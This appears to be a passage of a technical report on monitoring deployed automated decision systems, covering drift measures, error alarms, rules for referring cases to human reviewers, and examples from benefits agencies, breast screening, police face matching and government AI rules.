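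Podkopaev and Ramdas describe another way to avoid the delay, which is to start a new sequential test at every time step and raise an alarm when any test does. If each test has a 1 in 300 chance of a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 300 steps.

### Watching many groups at once

An overall error rate of 4% can hide a much higher rate among, say, claimants with irregular work. The agency may therefore want a separate chart for each of 20 groups, but more charts produce more false alarms, and each chart has a smaller sample.

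If each group makes up 5% of claims, an audit of 400 contains about 20 claims from each. The three-standard-deviation rule sets the alarm at 4 errors in 20. A single group then has a false alarm about one week in 135, and at least one of 20 groups has one about one week in seven. Setting the alarm at 6 errors reduces the rate across all 20 groups to about one week in 500, but if one group's error rate doubled from 4% to 8%, the average wait for an alarm would be about five years.

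No threshold solves this, because 20 claims a week provide too little information. The agency needs more data, which it can get by auditing extra claims from small groups or combining several months of results. DWP's fairness assessment of its advances model used a full year of requests. It also helps to choose in advance a few groups where a rise would do the most harm, and watch those most closely.

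The agency could also keep the sensitive limit of 4 errors but treat an alarm only as a reason to draw a fresh sample from that group. The alarm was probably due to chance if 200 new claims contain about 8 errors, but probably not if they contain 16 or more. The agency must judge the group on the new claims alone, because it picked the group for its bad result in the old ones.

### Measures of input drift

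Auditing takes time, whereas the agency can compare this week's claim forms with last year's almost immediately. What such a comparison can reveal depends on the type of drift:

- In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for any given input doesn't. More claimants might have irregular work, for example.
- In *label shift*, the base rate changes, but eligible and ineligible claims each look the same as before. A recession might bring in more people who qualify.
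- In *concept drift*, the right answer changes for the same inputs, as when a new law raises the limit on savings.
- A change in the system itself might come from a new model version or a payroll feed that starts using a different format.

Real changes often combine several of these. Podkopaev and Ramdas give the example of medical diagnosis, where an epidemic makes a disease more common while mutations change its symptoms.

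Banks have long experience of watching inputs, because they may wait a year or more to learn whether a borrower defaults. Their usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). To calculate it, they divide an input such as income into categories and compare the shares:

PSI = Σ (*P*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ) ln(*P*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ)

where *q*ⱼ is the share of past cases in category *j*, *P*ⱼ is the share of current ones, and Σ means adding up over all categories. The result is zero if nothing has changed. According to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, the customary cut-offs come from Lewis, an author on credit scoring. A PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and 0.25 or more a substantial one.

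These cut-offs are rules of thumb. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) calls them arbitrary and says the index's origins and properties are poorly documented. Yurdakul's *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (2018) notes that people use the cut-offs without reference to how often they give false alarms or miss changes. Those rates depend heavily on sample size. With 100 claims in ten equal categories, chance alone would push the PSI above 0.1 about a third of the time. With 10,000 claims, chance would rarely push it above 0.002, so a cut-off of 0.1 would miss changes far larger than chance could explain.

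The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test has the opposite weakness, because in large samples it flags changes too small to matter. It finds the largest gap between two distributions' cumulative shares, such as the percentage of claimants earning less than each possible amount, and calculates how likely a gap that large would be by chance. The larger the sample, the less likely it is that chance would produce a given gap. In an example from Du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. The test gives a probability of 0.15%, so a bank following the usual rule would declare its customers "unstable" over a change that makes no practical difference.

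### Drift without harm, and harm without visible drift

Neither measure contains information about errors, so the size of a change isn't a reliable guide to how serious it is. For example, if the share of people applying online rises from 50% to 80%, the PSI is 0.42, well into Lewis's top category. But the error rate doesn't change if the system handles online and paper claims equally well.

Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the system gets 2% of claims wrong for people with one steady employer and 22% wrong for people with irregular work. If irregular workers rise from 10% of claimants to 20%, the error rate goes from 4% to 6%, but the PSI is 0.08, which counts as no substantial change. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a different measure that would detect this shift, the largest *relative* change in any category. Here it is 100%, because the share of irregular workers doubled. The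 user sets the cut-off according to how much damage an inaccurate model could do. The measure reacts easily to small categories, where a few extra people make a large relative difference.

Concept drift, such as the new limit on savings, can make the system wrongly refuse people who now qualify while every input measure stays at zero.

A system's outputs are another early signal, though just as ambiguous. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted alerts from the original Epic Sepsis Model at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases to 21% three weeks after. Total alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan switched off the alerts in April 2020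 after nurses reported too many.

A simple control chart would have detected this early. In the nine weeks up to and including the first cases, the daily share of patients with alerts ranged from 8.5% to 9.6%. A limit three standard deviations above the average for those weeks is about 10.3%, and the share was 10.6% the next week. Nine weeks is a short baseline, so this limit is rough, but the share kept rising well above it.

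The chart wouldn't have shown whether the model was getting worse. Hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct. The study didn't measure accuracy. Its researchers note that even accurate alerts can disrupt a short-staffed hospital, and that many sepsis response procedures are designed for bacterial infections.

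Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) compared drift with accuracy in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They ran a model that checks chest X-rays for 14 conditions on 239,235 images from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A drift detector that used both the images and the model's outputs detected the change after a delay, but the model's average AUC across the 14 conditions hardly changed.

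The detector's sensitivity varied in ways that are hard to explain. In simulated shifts, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but an increase in those aged 65 or over had to reach 30% before it was detected. The detector also needed many images. It detected a 40% increase in male patients with 4,000 images, but no increase of any size tested with 500. A small clinic might take months to produce 4,000 X-rays.

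Kore and colleagues argue that hospitals should monitor drift anyway. When correct diagnoses won't be known for weeks, a drift alarm can prompt the hospital to pay for a proper check now. They also found that a stable average score can hide larger changes for individual conditions. If a model's 14 categories don't include a new disease such as COVID-19, its score on them is little evidence of how it handles that disease.

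Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful*, tested whether drift monitors react to changes that can't affect a model's answer. A neural network turns an image into a long list of internal numbers and calculates its answer from them. Some changes to those numbers cancel out and leave the answer the same. The researchers made six such changes across two chest X-ray models. A monitor tracking the internal numbers raised an alarm all six times, and one tracking the outputs never did. When the researchers altered the images themselves, for example by blurring or darkening them, the internal monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%.

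Changes in the average output probability best predicted worsening probability estimates, but a measure based on the models' internal numbers best predicted worsening AUC, so the results do not justify monitoring outputs alone. The distortions were also artificial, and the models performed below the study's own quality standard on these images. The results still show that a statistically sound drift alarm can be irrelevant to the people the system serves.

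### An alarm only for harmful shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas propose ignoring drift as such and raising an alarm only when errors have risen by more than the user is willing to accept. Their method needs right answers for at least some live cases, though these can arrive late. For the benefits system, it works like this:

1. Choose the harm to track, such as the share of claims decided wrongly, and a tolerance, perhaps one percentage point.
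2. Estimate the error rate before release and calculate an upper bound on it. If the agency found 4% errors in 4,000 claims, the true rate is unlikely to be above about 4.7%.
3. As each week's audit arrives, calculate a lower bound on the average error rate since release. This has to be a sequential bound, valid at every look.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound is higher than the upper bound plus the tolerance, here 5.7%.

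The user chooses how likely each of the two bounds is to be wrong. If each has a 2.5% chance of error, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. This holds whatever form the drift takes, even if it changes from week to week.

In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network to read handwritten digits and then fed it distorted images in batches of 50. They set the tolerance at a 10-point rise in errors. Only sliding the digit sideways consistently set off the alarm, though to a human eye it is arguably the mildest distortion they tried. The network coped with some distortions that look worse, so a person inspecting the images would probably have misjudged which ones would cause the most errors.

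The method can be slow to raise an alarm. By a rough calculation, if the agency's error rate rose to 8% immediately after release, the alarm would come after three or four weeks of audits. A rise to 6% could take years to detect because 6% is so close to the 5.7% line. Later rises also take longer to detect because the method averages all the weeks since release. After 20 weeks at 4%, the rate would have to stay at 8% for about 15 weeks before even the true average passed 5.7%. Starting a new test every week keeps earlier good weeks from hiding a later rise. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows for a similar method that the expected delay shrinks as the increase in errors grows.

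More labels would also help, and a model can supply them cheaply. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human-checked answers with many machine-made ones, correcting the machine's bias in the same way as prediction-powered inference. The guarantee against false alarms stays the same however poor the machine's answers are, as long as the user sets their weight before seeing that week's data. In tests on images, language models and telecommunications, the method raised correct alarms sooner than using the human answers alone.

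A benefits agency could reasonably use this kind of test to decide whether to take a drastic step such as withdrawing the system, and a cumulative sum to decide whether to start looking for a fault. Input drift can be an early warning that prompts an extra audit.

### What happens after an alert

Rao and colleagues report that workshop attendees noted a lack of guidance on how to respond to incidents. Sidhu and colleagues recommend giving each alert a severity level that determines who handles it, and warn that checking large numbers of alerts becomes a burden in itself. The agency could write a scheme like this before release:

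| Response | When it applies | What people do | Owner | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 28 errors in an audit, or a cumulative sum above 9 | Check the audit, data feeds and recent software changes | Monitoring manager | Three working days |
| Review more cases | No harmless explanation found | Have caseworkers confirm every refusal, and audit extra claims | Head of claims | Two weeks |
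| Restrict use | Extra audits confirm the rise, or trace it to certain claims | Stop automatic decisions on the affected claims | Service director | One day to act |
| Stop | The fault affects all claims, or causes a failure the agency has called unacceptable | Return every claim to the old process | A named senior official, with a deputy | Four hours to act |

The owner should be a named person who can be reached by telephone, because a committee that meets monthly can't act within four hours. If a time limit expires without a decision, the next response should begin automatically. Otherwise the system can keep sending wrong letters during an investigation that lasts months. A severe failure should trigger the response in the bottom row immediately.

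An investigation should begin with the audit, because a new checker who is stricter than the others can raise the error count even if the system hasn't changed. If the audit is sound, staff can look for a broken data feed, a model update from the vendor, or a change in the rules or the mix of claimants.

Every response has drawbacks. Confirming all refusals could mean reviewing 1,200 claims a week, and it would not catch claims that were wrongly paid. When Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts, it also lost the correct ones. An organization can stop using a system only if it still has the old process and enough trained people to run it. Wong, Cao and colleagues argue that hospitals using such systems have a responsibility to be able to assess and disable them quickly.

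*Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future* (Catapang, 2026) proposes a more elaborate scheme of this kind, with measurable triggers, set routes for escalating problems, and automatic return to an earlier version. Catapang has published a plan for evaluating the scheme but no results yet, so the case for graded responses rests mostly on common sense and practice in other industries.

### When to reset a threshold

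A threshold depends on a baseline, and some changes make the old baseline meaningless. The agency should recalculate the baseline after it installs a new model version, changes its definition of an error, audits more or fewer claims, or has to apply a new law. It should use fresh audits and leave out any weeks when it knew the system was faulty.

The limits also need to be reset when the system improves, which is easy to forget because nobody complains about an improvement. If an update cuts the error rate from 4% to 2%, the upper limit should fall from 28 errors to 17. If the old limit stays in place, the error rate could return to 4% and the chart would raise an alarm only about once in 300 weeks.

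Some monitoring software updates the baseline automatically, for example by comparing each week with the previous ten. This saves work but can hide a slow decline. If the error rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a week, it will go from 4% to 6.6% in a year, and no week will look much worse than the ten before it. A fixed baseline, which people change only on purpose, avoids this problem.

Raising an alert threshold even slightly can greatly delay the detection of a real problem. Raising the agency's limit from 28 errors to 32 would nearly eliminate the nuisance of false alarms, but the average wait for an alert after the error rate rises to 6% would go from 4.4 weeks to 16. By then, the system would have made more than 3,000 extra mistakes instead of about 900.

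Staff who complain about false alarms are sometimes right. If false alarms come much more often than calculated, the baseline may be too low, or weekly counts may vary more than they would under a binomial distribution. Either is a good reason to recalculate. If false alarms come as often as calculated but are still too frequent, the agency can audit more claims or switch to a cumulative sum before accepting slower detection.

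Catapang fixes the criteria for success in advance so that nobody can adjust thresholds after seeing the results. An agency can apply the same principle by requiring that any change be justified in writing and approved by someone who isn't responsible for the system's performance. The request for a change should include the new average wait and the number of extra wrong decisions it implies. Staff could then run the old threshold alongside the new one for a few months to see which alerts the change had removed and check whether any of them were real.

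## Which single decisions should go to a person?

A system that stays below its alert threshold still makes mistakes, but having caseworkers check all 10,000 claims a week would defeat the purpose of using the system. The agency needs a rule for choosing which claims a caseworker reviews before the decision goes out.

### The referral rule

Reviewing a claim is worthwhile if the expected saving is greater than the cost of the review:

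*p* × *c* × *L* > *r*

Here *p* is the chance that the system's output is wrong, *c* is the catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct), *L* is the loss from a wrong decision and *r* is the cost of one review.

Suppose a wrong decision costs £500, counting hardship, appeals and money paid in error, and a half-hour review costs £15. If caseworkers catch 60% of wrong outputs, a review is worth its cost when *p*, the probability that the output is wrong, is above 15/(0.6 × 500), or 5%. If they catch only 30%, the threshold doubles to 10%. An agency with weak reviewers should therefore send them fewer claims and find out why they miss so many errors, rather than add more checks.

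*L* is the hardest figure to agree on. With a catch rate of 60%, a loss of £300 gives a threshold of 8.3% and a loss of £1,000 gives 2.5%. An agency that can't agree on a figure can calculate the loss implied by its current referral range. In this example, the system pays claims that score below 0.5, except that it refers any claim scoring between 0.3 and 0.7 to a person. If the scores are read as probabilities, a payment at a score of 0.3 has a 30% chance of being wrong. Not referring claims below that score implies that a wrong decision costs at most 15/(0.3 × 0.6), or £83. If a wrong decision cost £500, the referral range would run from 0.05 to 0.95.

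The loss may also differ by type of error. If a wrong refusal costs £2,000, the threshold for reviewing a refusal falls to 1.25%, and almost every refusal should go to a caseworker.

Caseworkers also change some right answers to wrong ones. If *d* is the chance that they spoil a correct output, the rule becomes

*p* × *c* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *r*

With *d* at 2% and a catch rate of 60%, the threshold rises from 5% to about 8%. Even if reviews were free, they would do more harm than good on claims with a *p* below *d*/(*c* + *d*), or 3.2%. If caseworkers reviewed all 10,000 claims, they would correct 240 of the 400 errors but introduce 192 new ones, so the agency would spend £150,000 to reduce the total by 48.

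### Chow's reject option

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer, or "reject" a case, comes from early work on pattern recognition. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces the best rule for doing so to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Under this rule, the machine rejects a case when its chance of being wrong exceeds the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error. If the probabilities are right, no other rule gives fewer errors for the same number of rejections.

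Chow's rule is the referral rule with perfect reviewers, who catch every error and introduce none. For the agency, the threshold would then be 15/500, or 3%. The 8% threshold above is higher only because the reviewers make mistakes.

Both rules compare *p* with a fixed number, so the model's scores have to be calibrated. If claims that appear to have a 4% chance of error are really wrong 12% of the time, reviewing each one would save £36 on average, but none of them is reviewed. The scores can also overstate the chance of error. In the earlier audit example, scores between 0.3 and 0.7 implied an error rate of at least 30% on the referred claims, but the system was wrong on 20% of them. The agency should use the 20% figure because it comes from checked claims.

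Chatrath and colleagues point out that a threshold can work without calibration if the scores rank cases in the right order. An agency that has time for 1,000 reviews can send reviewers the 1,000 claims with the least certain scores. It needs true probabilities only to work out whether 1,000 is the right number of claims to review.

### How much to automate

To choose that number, the agency can take claims whose right answers it knows, sort them from least to most certain, and count the errors. Scaled to a week of 10,000 claims, the result might be:

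| Claims, least certain first | Errors | Error rate in this group | Share automated if the agency refers this group and those above it | Error rate among automated claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 90% | 2.2% |
| Next 1,000 | 80 | 8% | 80% | 1.5% |
| Next 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 70% | 1.1% |
| Next 2,000 | 40 | 2% | 50% | 0.8% |
| Last 5,000 | 40 | 0.8% | 0% | – |

Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk–coverage curve. Researchers call the general approach selective prediction, because the system answers only some cases.

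The agency should use the third column to decide where to stop referring claims, because the error rate on the curve keeps falling as more claims go to people. With a threshold of 5%, it should refer the first two groups. Reviewing the second group costs £15,000 and saves 80 × 0.6 × £500, or £24,000. Reviewing the third would also cost £15,000 but save only £12,000.

The curve also doesn't show how many errors remain after caseworkers review the referred claims. If the agency refers 2,000 claims containing 280 errors and caseworkers catch 60% of them, 112 errors remain. Adding the 120 errors in the automated claims gives 232. The overall error rate is therefore 2.3%, so reporting only the 1.5% from the table would understate it.

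### The READY study

Chatrath and colleagues drew such curves for AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out a task in several steps. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. They gave 750 hospital audit cases to each of 16 agent systems. In one type of case, the agent had to establish whether an intensive-care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searched the patient's record, applied the clinical standard, and answered yes, no, not enough data or medically ambiguous. It also gave its confidence as a percentage, and the researchers counted any case where confidence fell below a cut-off as going to a human reviewer.

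Each system's cut-off was set on half of the cases and tested on the other half. One target was to get 76% of cases right overall, assuming human reviewers would get 90% of their share right. Working alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. To reach the target, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better predicted its mistakes.

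Chatrath and colleagues warn against reading too much into a single target, because many systems stated only a few confidence levels, which left few possible cut-offs. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five levels and could reach 76% only by sending every case to a person.

Some cut-offs that had looked good on the first half of the cases failed on the second half. GLM-5.2 needed review of only 10.9% of cases and scored 76.2% in the second half, but the lower limit of its margin of error was 72.5%, so the researchers didn't count it as meeting the target. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of the cut-offs passed when they had aimed five points above the target in the first half, compared with 46% when they had aimed for the target itself.

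The 90% was an assumption, and no reviewer looked at a case. Changing it had a large effect on how many cases needed review, averaged over the 16 systems and 31 targets:

| Assumed share of reviewed cases that people get right | Average share of cases needing review |
|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% |
| 85% | 65.1% |
| 90% | 53.0% |
| 95% | 44.6% |
| 100% | 38.9% |

Chatrath and colleagues fix the accuracy that the whole process must reach, so weaker reviewers have to handle more cases to make up the shortfall. The referral rule gives weaker reviewers fewer cases because it weighs the cost of each review against the harm it prevents and accepts whatever accuracy results. An agency with a legal or political limit on errors has a fixed target, so the first calculation applies to it. If its reviewers are weak, it may be unable to meet that target however many cases they review. With reviewers who were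 80% accurate, the highest target that any system reached while still deciding some cases alone was 77.5%.

Even 90% accuracy on the referred answers is hard to reach. If half of them are wrong before review and reviewers make 3% of the right ones wrong, they must correct 83% of the wrong ones.

### Conformal methods

A cut-off chosen from a curve carries no guarantee for next month's claims. Conformal methods provide one, under certain conditions. The agency could apply them like this:

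1. Take 1,000 claims with known answers that the model has not trained on.
2. For each claim, subtract the probability that the model gave to the right answer from 1. A large result means the model was badly wrong.
3. Choose an acceptable failure rate, such as 2%, and sort the results. The formula for the cut-off is the (*n* + 1) × 0.98th smallest, rounded up, which is the 981st. Suppose it is 0.7.
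4. For each new claim, keep every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − 0.7, or 0.3. If only one answer remains, the system acts on it. If both remain, the claim goes to a caseworker.

With these numbers, the method refers claims that score between 0.3 and 0.7, the range the agency already uses. But the agency now knows that, on average, the system will decide alone and get wrong at most 2% of all claims, even if the scores are badly calibrated.

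The guarantee holds only if the new claims come from the same population as the 1,000, so it can fail if the claims change over time. It is also an average over all claimants, so some groups may fare much worse. The agency can run the procedure separately for each group if it has enough checked claims from each.

### Learning to defer

People catch some kinds of mistake more often than others, but the referral rule so far uses one catch rate for every claim. Suppose two claims each have an 8% chance of being wrong. The likely mistake in the first is a duplicate pay record, and caseworkers catch 90% of those by phoning the employer. The likely mistake in the second is an error in averaging a year of irregular earnings, and caseworkers catch 20% of those. Reviewing the first claim saves £36 on average and reviewing the second saves £8, so only the first is worth the £15 cost of a review.

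"Learning to defer" is a set of methods that build this difference into the model. Developers train the model on cases for which they have both the right answer and a person's decision, so that it refers a case when the person is more likely to be right, rather than whenever it is uncertain. The data is hard to get because the agency would need caseworkers' decisions on all kinds of claims, including those the system now decides alone, and new decisions when experienced staff leave.

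A simpler precaution is to measure the catch rate on the claims the rule refers to people. Chatrath and colleagues note that a selective rule may send people systematically harder cases, so a catch rate from a random sample of errors could be too high.

### When staff time runs out

In the table above, 2,000 claims a week need review. If the agency has staff for only 1,000, the caseworkers review the riskiest claims first and stop when the week ends. If the last claim they reach has a 12% chance of being wrong, the agency's threshold is in practice 12%, whatever its official policy. Reviewing a claim at that threshold saves 0.12 × 0.6 × £500, or £36, and costs £15, so hiring more caseworkers would pay for itself.

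Claims of different kinds should go in one queue, ordered by *p* × *c* × *L* divided by review time. A ten-minute review that saves £20 should come before an hour-long one that saves £60.

If the agency keeps referring more claims than it can review, the waiting itself does harm. With 2,000 referrals and 1,800 reviews a week, 2,000 claims are waiting after ten weeks, and a new claimant waits more than a week for a review to start. Delays can build up even when staff can keep pace on average. In the simplest textbook queue, with one reviewer and claims arriving at random, the average wait is four times the average review time when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, and 19 times when that rises to 95%. If reviews average half an hour, the wait increases from two hours to nine and a half.

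If reviewers always take the riskiest claim first, a moderately risky one can also wait indefinitely, so the agency should set a maximum wait and decide in advance what happens to a claim that reaches that limit. Sending out the system's refusal unreviewed would be the worst choice, because the agency referred the claim to a person because the refusal might be wrong. A provisional payment would usually do less harm.

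### One radiologist or two

Breast screening has the same shortage of reviewers. In standard double reading, two radiologists examine every mammogram, although most show no cancer. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether an AI risk score could show which scans needed a second reader.

The software scored each scan from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single reader. That averages 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, or 45% fewer.

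*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives almost the same figure for the drop in reading workload, 44.2%. The trial randomised 105,915 women. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard double reading, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). False positives did not rise significantly. For an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, *Augmentation or erosion?* reports rates of 6.1 and 5.1, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

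Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more isn't necessarily good. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds after a scan that seemed clear. The *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* position paper reports 12% fewer interval cancers in the AI group. The difference was not statistically significant, but researchers had designed the comparison to show that AI support was no worse, and the result gives no sign of extra missed cancers. The paper also reports a significant 6.7% increase in sensitivity, but doesn't make clear whether this means percentage points. It concludes that the results confirm a role for AI in screening, and notes that most of the additional cancers detected were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

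The trial is good evidence that a risk score can direct scarce reviewers without loss, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the referral rule. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the software also gave the radiologists decision support while they read, which may account for much of the increase in detection. And a radiologist looked at every scan, so the trial provides no support for letting a system decide low-risk cases alone.

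The same referral threshold can also select different cases when the software changes. In the comparison of versions, the one used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of cancers found at screening, while a newer one gave it to 93.5%. Both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers, which are the hardest to see, so more than half of those would have had only one reader under the MASAI rule.

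### Police face matching

British police use a different kind of threshold to decide which face matches a person sees. When they search the Police National Database for a face, such as one from a CCTV image, the software compares it with about 19 million custody photographs and returns those with a similarity score above the threshold. A trained operator then reviews them. A high threshold saves the operator time and spares people false suspicion, but it also hides some true matches.

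The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this trade-off for the software then in use, made by Cognitec. Its test images came from 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 images, most of them custody photographs, with equal numbers of women and men from three ethnic groups. In 3,513 searches the person was in the database, and in 3,914 the person was not, so any match was false. The results depended heavily on the threshold:

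| Threshold | True match found | False match, all | False match, White | False match, Asian | False match, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women produced a false match 9.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for White women. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so the 9.9% figure could be off by about five percentage points either way, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

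Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches but revealed a different inequality. At that threshold, the software found the true match for 97.9% of Asian subjects, 91.3% of White subjects and 86.9% of Black subjects. The test was also easier than real use in some ways, because most photographs were clear and the database was about a hundredth of the size of the real one, which leaves fewer chances for a false match.

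Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold after police chiefs learnt in September 2024 of the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer investigative leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the number of searches at about 25,000 a month, so the change would have cut searches with a match from about 14,000 to 3,500 a month.

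The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police now use. But the Home Office's summary describes a setting that finds the true match in over 99% of searches, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower in the laboratory's results.

The fall from 56% to 14% counts true and false matches together, so it doesn't measure how many leads were lost. At 0.70 in the laboratory's test, a third of searches for people who weren't in the database still returned someone. Some of the lost matches must have been useful, since CCTV images are often poor and a true match may score low. Nobody can judge whether the reversal was right without knowing how many matches led to the right person under each setting, and forces don't seem to have kept such records. According to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*,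 inspectors found that forces generally couldn't show the searches had improved their performance.

The Home Office defends the low threshold by saying that a trained operator and an investigator check every match and look for other evidence. Under the referral rule, a low threshold is acceptable if people reject nearly all the wrong faces. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, casts doubt on that in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, which says that some less experienced investigators didn't always understand that they had to corroborate a match. The lower threshold also gives leads to the forces that asked for it, while a false match harms someone who had no say in the decision.

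Small adjustments to the threshold matter with other software too. Computer Weekly reports that an earlier laboratory test of a live system made by NEC found no significant difference between groups at a threshold of 0.6. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that a significant imbalance appeared at 0.58 and 0.56. Scores from different products aren't comparable, so 0.6 on one system is no guide to the right setting on another.

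### Categories that should always go to a person

The agency should refer some kinds of claim to a person every time, without calculating *p*. If wrongly refusing a terminally ill claimant counts as a loss of £50,000, review is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 0.05%. To show that the system's error rate on such claims is below that, the agency would need about 6,000 checked refusals with no mistakes, and it may not see that many in decades.

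The same applies when the agency has no basis for estimating *p*. The system's past record is a poor guide to claims in the first weeks after a change in the law, or to claims where the request for tax records failed. The law may also require a person to make some decisions, however accurate the system is.

READY offers some evidence that category rules needn't waste reviewers' time. Chatrath and colleagues tried a rule that sent every "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous" verdict to a person. They expected it to cause needless review of answers that were often right, but it reduced the average share of cases reviewed from 53.0% to 48.9%. The systems' stated confidence probably explains this, because it was a weaker warning of error than the category. The systems were right on 86% of their "yes" verdicts and 34% of their "medically ambiguous" ones, but their average confidence fell only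 from 89% to 80%.

Each new category adds work, however, and officials find it easier to add one after a scandal than to remove one later. If the agency's staff can review 1,000 claims a week and 600 fall into fixed categories, they can review only 400 others, and some of the claims they leave out may be riskier than those in the fixed categories. To check, the agency can compare how often caseworkers correct claims in each category with how often they correct claims referred because of their score.

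### Why confident outputs still need sampling

Under the referral rule, the 5,000 most certain claims in the table aren't worth reviewing. Each has a 0.8% chance of being wrong, so a £15 review saves only £2.40 on average. But random checks have a benefit that the £2.40 doesn't include. They help the agency find out whether the error rate is still 0.8%, and every calculation in this section depends on figures like this.

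A score also reflects only the data the system has received. Faulty data, such as duplicate pay records, can raise the system's confidence in a wrong answer and so prevent a caseworker from reviewing the claim.

If the agency randomly draws 100 of the claims the system is most certain about each week, it should find about eight errors in ten weeks if the error rate is still 0.8%, and about 30 if the rate has risen to 3%. Each sampled claim needs the full audit check, not a quick look at the file.

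A sampling rule works only if someone carries it out. Police forces in England and Wales must audit 1% of their facial recognition records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that two forces had audited the correct number of records and ten had audited more. Seven forces had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who couldn't get into the database, and 22 sent in an incomplete return or none.

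## What do government rules require, and when must a whole system be reviewed?

An agency that sets its own alert thresholds can also ignore the alerts. Government rules remove some of that freedom by requiring people to review a whole system on a set date, after a change, when a measured result crosses a limit, or after an incident. But the rules rarely specify how often reviews must happen or how bad a result or incident must be to trigger one. The organisation that runs or sells the system usually decides.

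### The rules and the systems they cover

Two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees US federal agencies, show how much a rule's wording can matter. OMB issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) in March 2024 under President Biden. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) replaced it in April 2025 under President Trump.

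Both memos set minimum practices for AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. M-25-21 calls such AI "high-impact" and presumes this includes AI that decides claims for critical federal benefits or looks for benefit fraud. A system can be high-impact even if a caseworker approves every refusal.

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to assess who is eligible for essential benefits. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it. An agency that builds its own system is both the provider and the deployer.

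These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives 27 July 2026 as the date the amendments took effect. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply, so a benefits office could have years left to do this for a system it already runs.

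Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers federal departments. A department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels according to how serious and how reversible its effects are.

### Tests in real conditions

M-24-10 required agencies to test AI "for performance in a real-world context" before using it. The test conditions had to be as close as possible to those of actual use. If the results didn't show that the system would deliver its expected benefits with its risks under control, the agency was not supposed to use it. An office that had not helped develop the system had to review the results.

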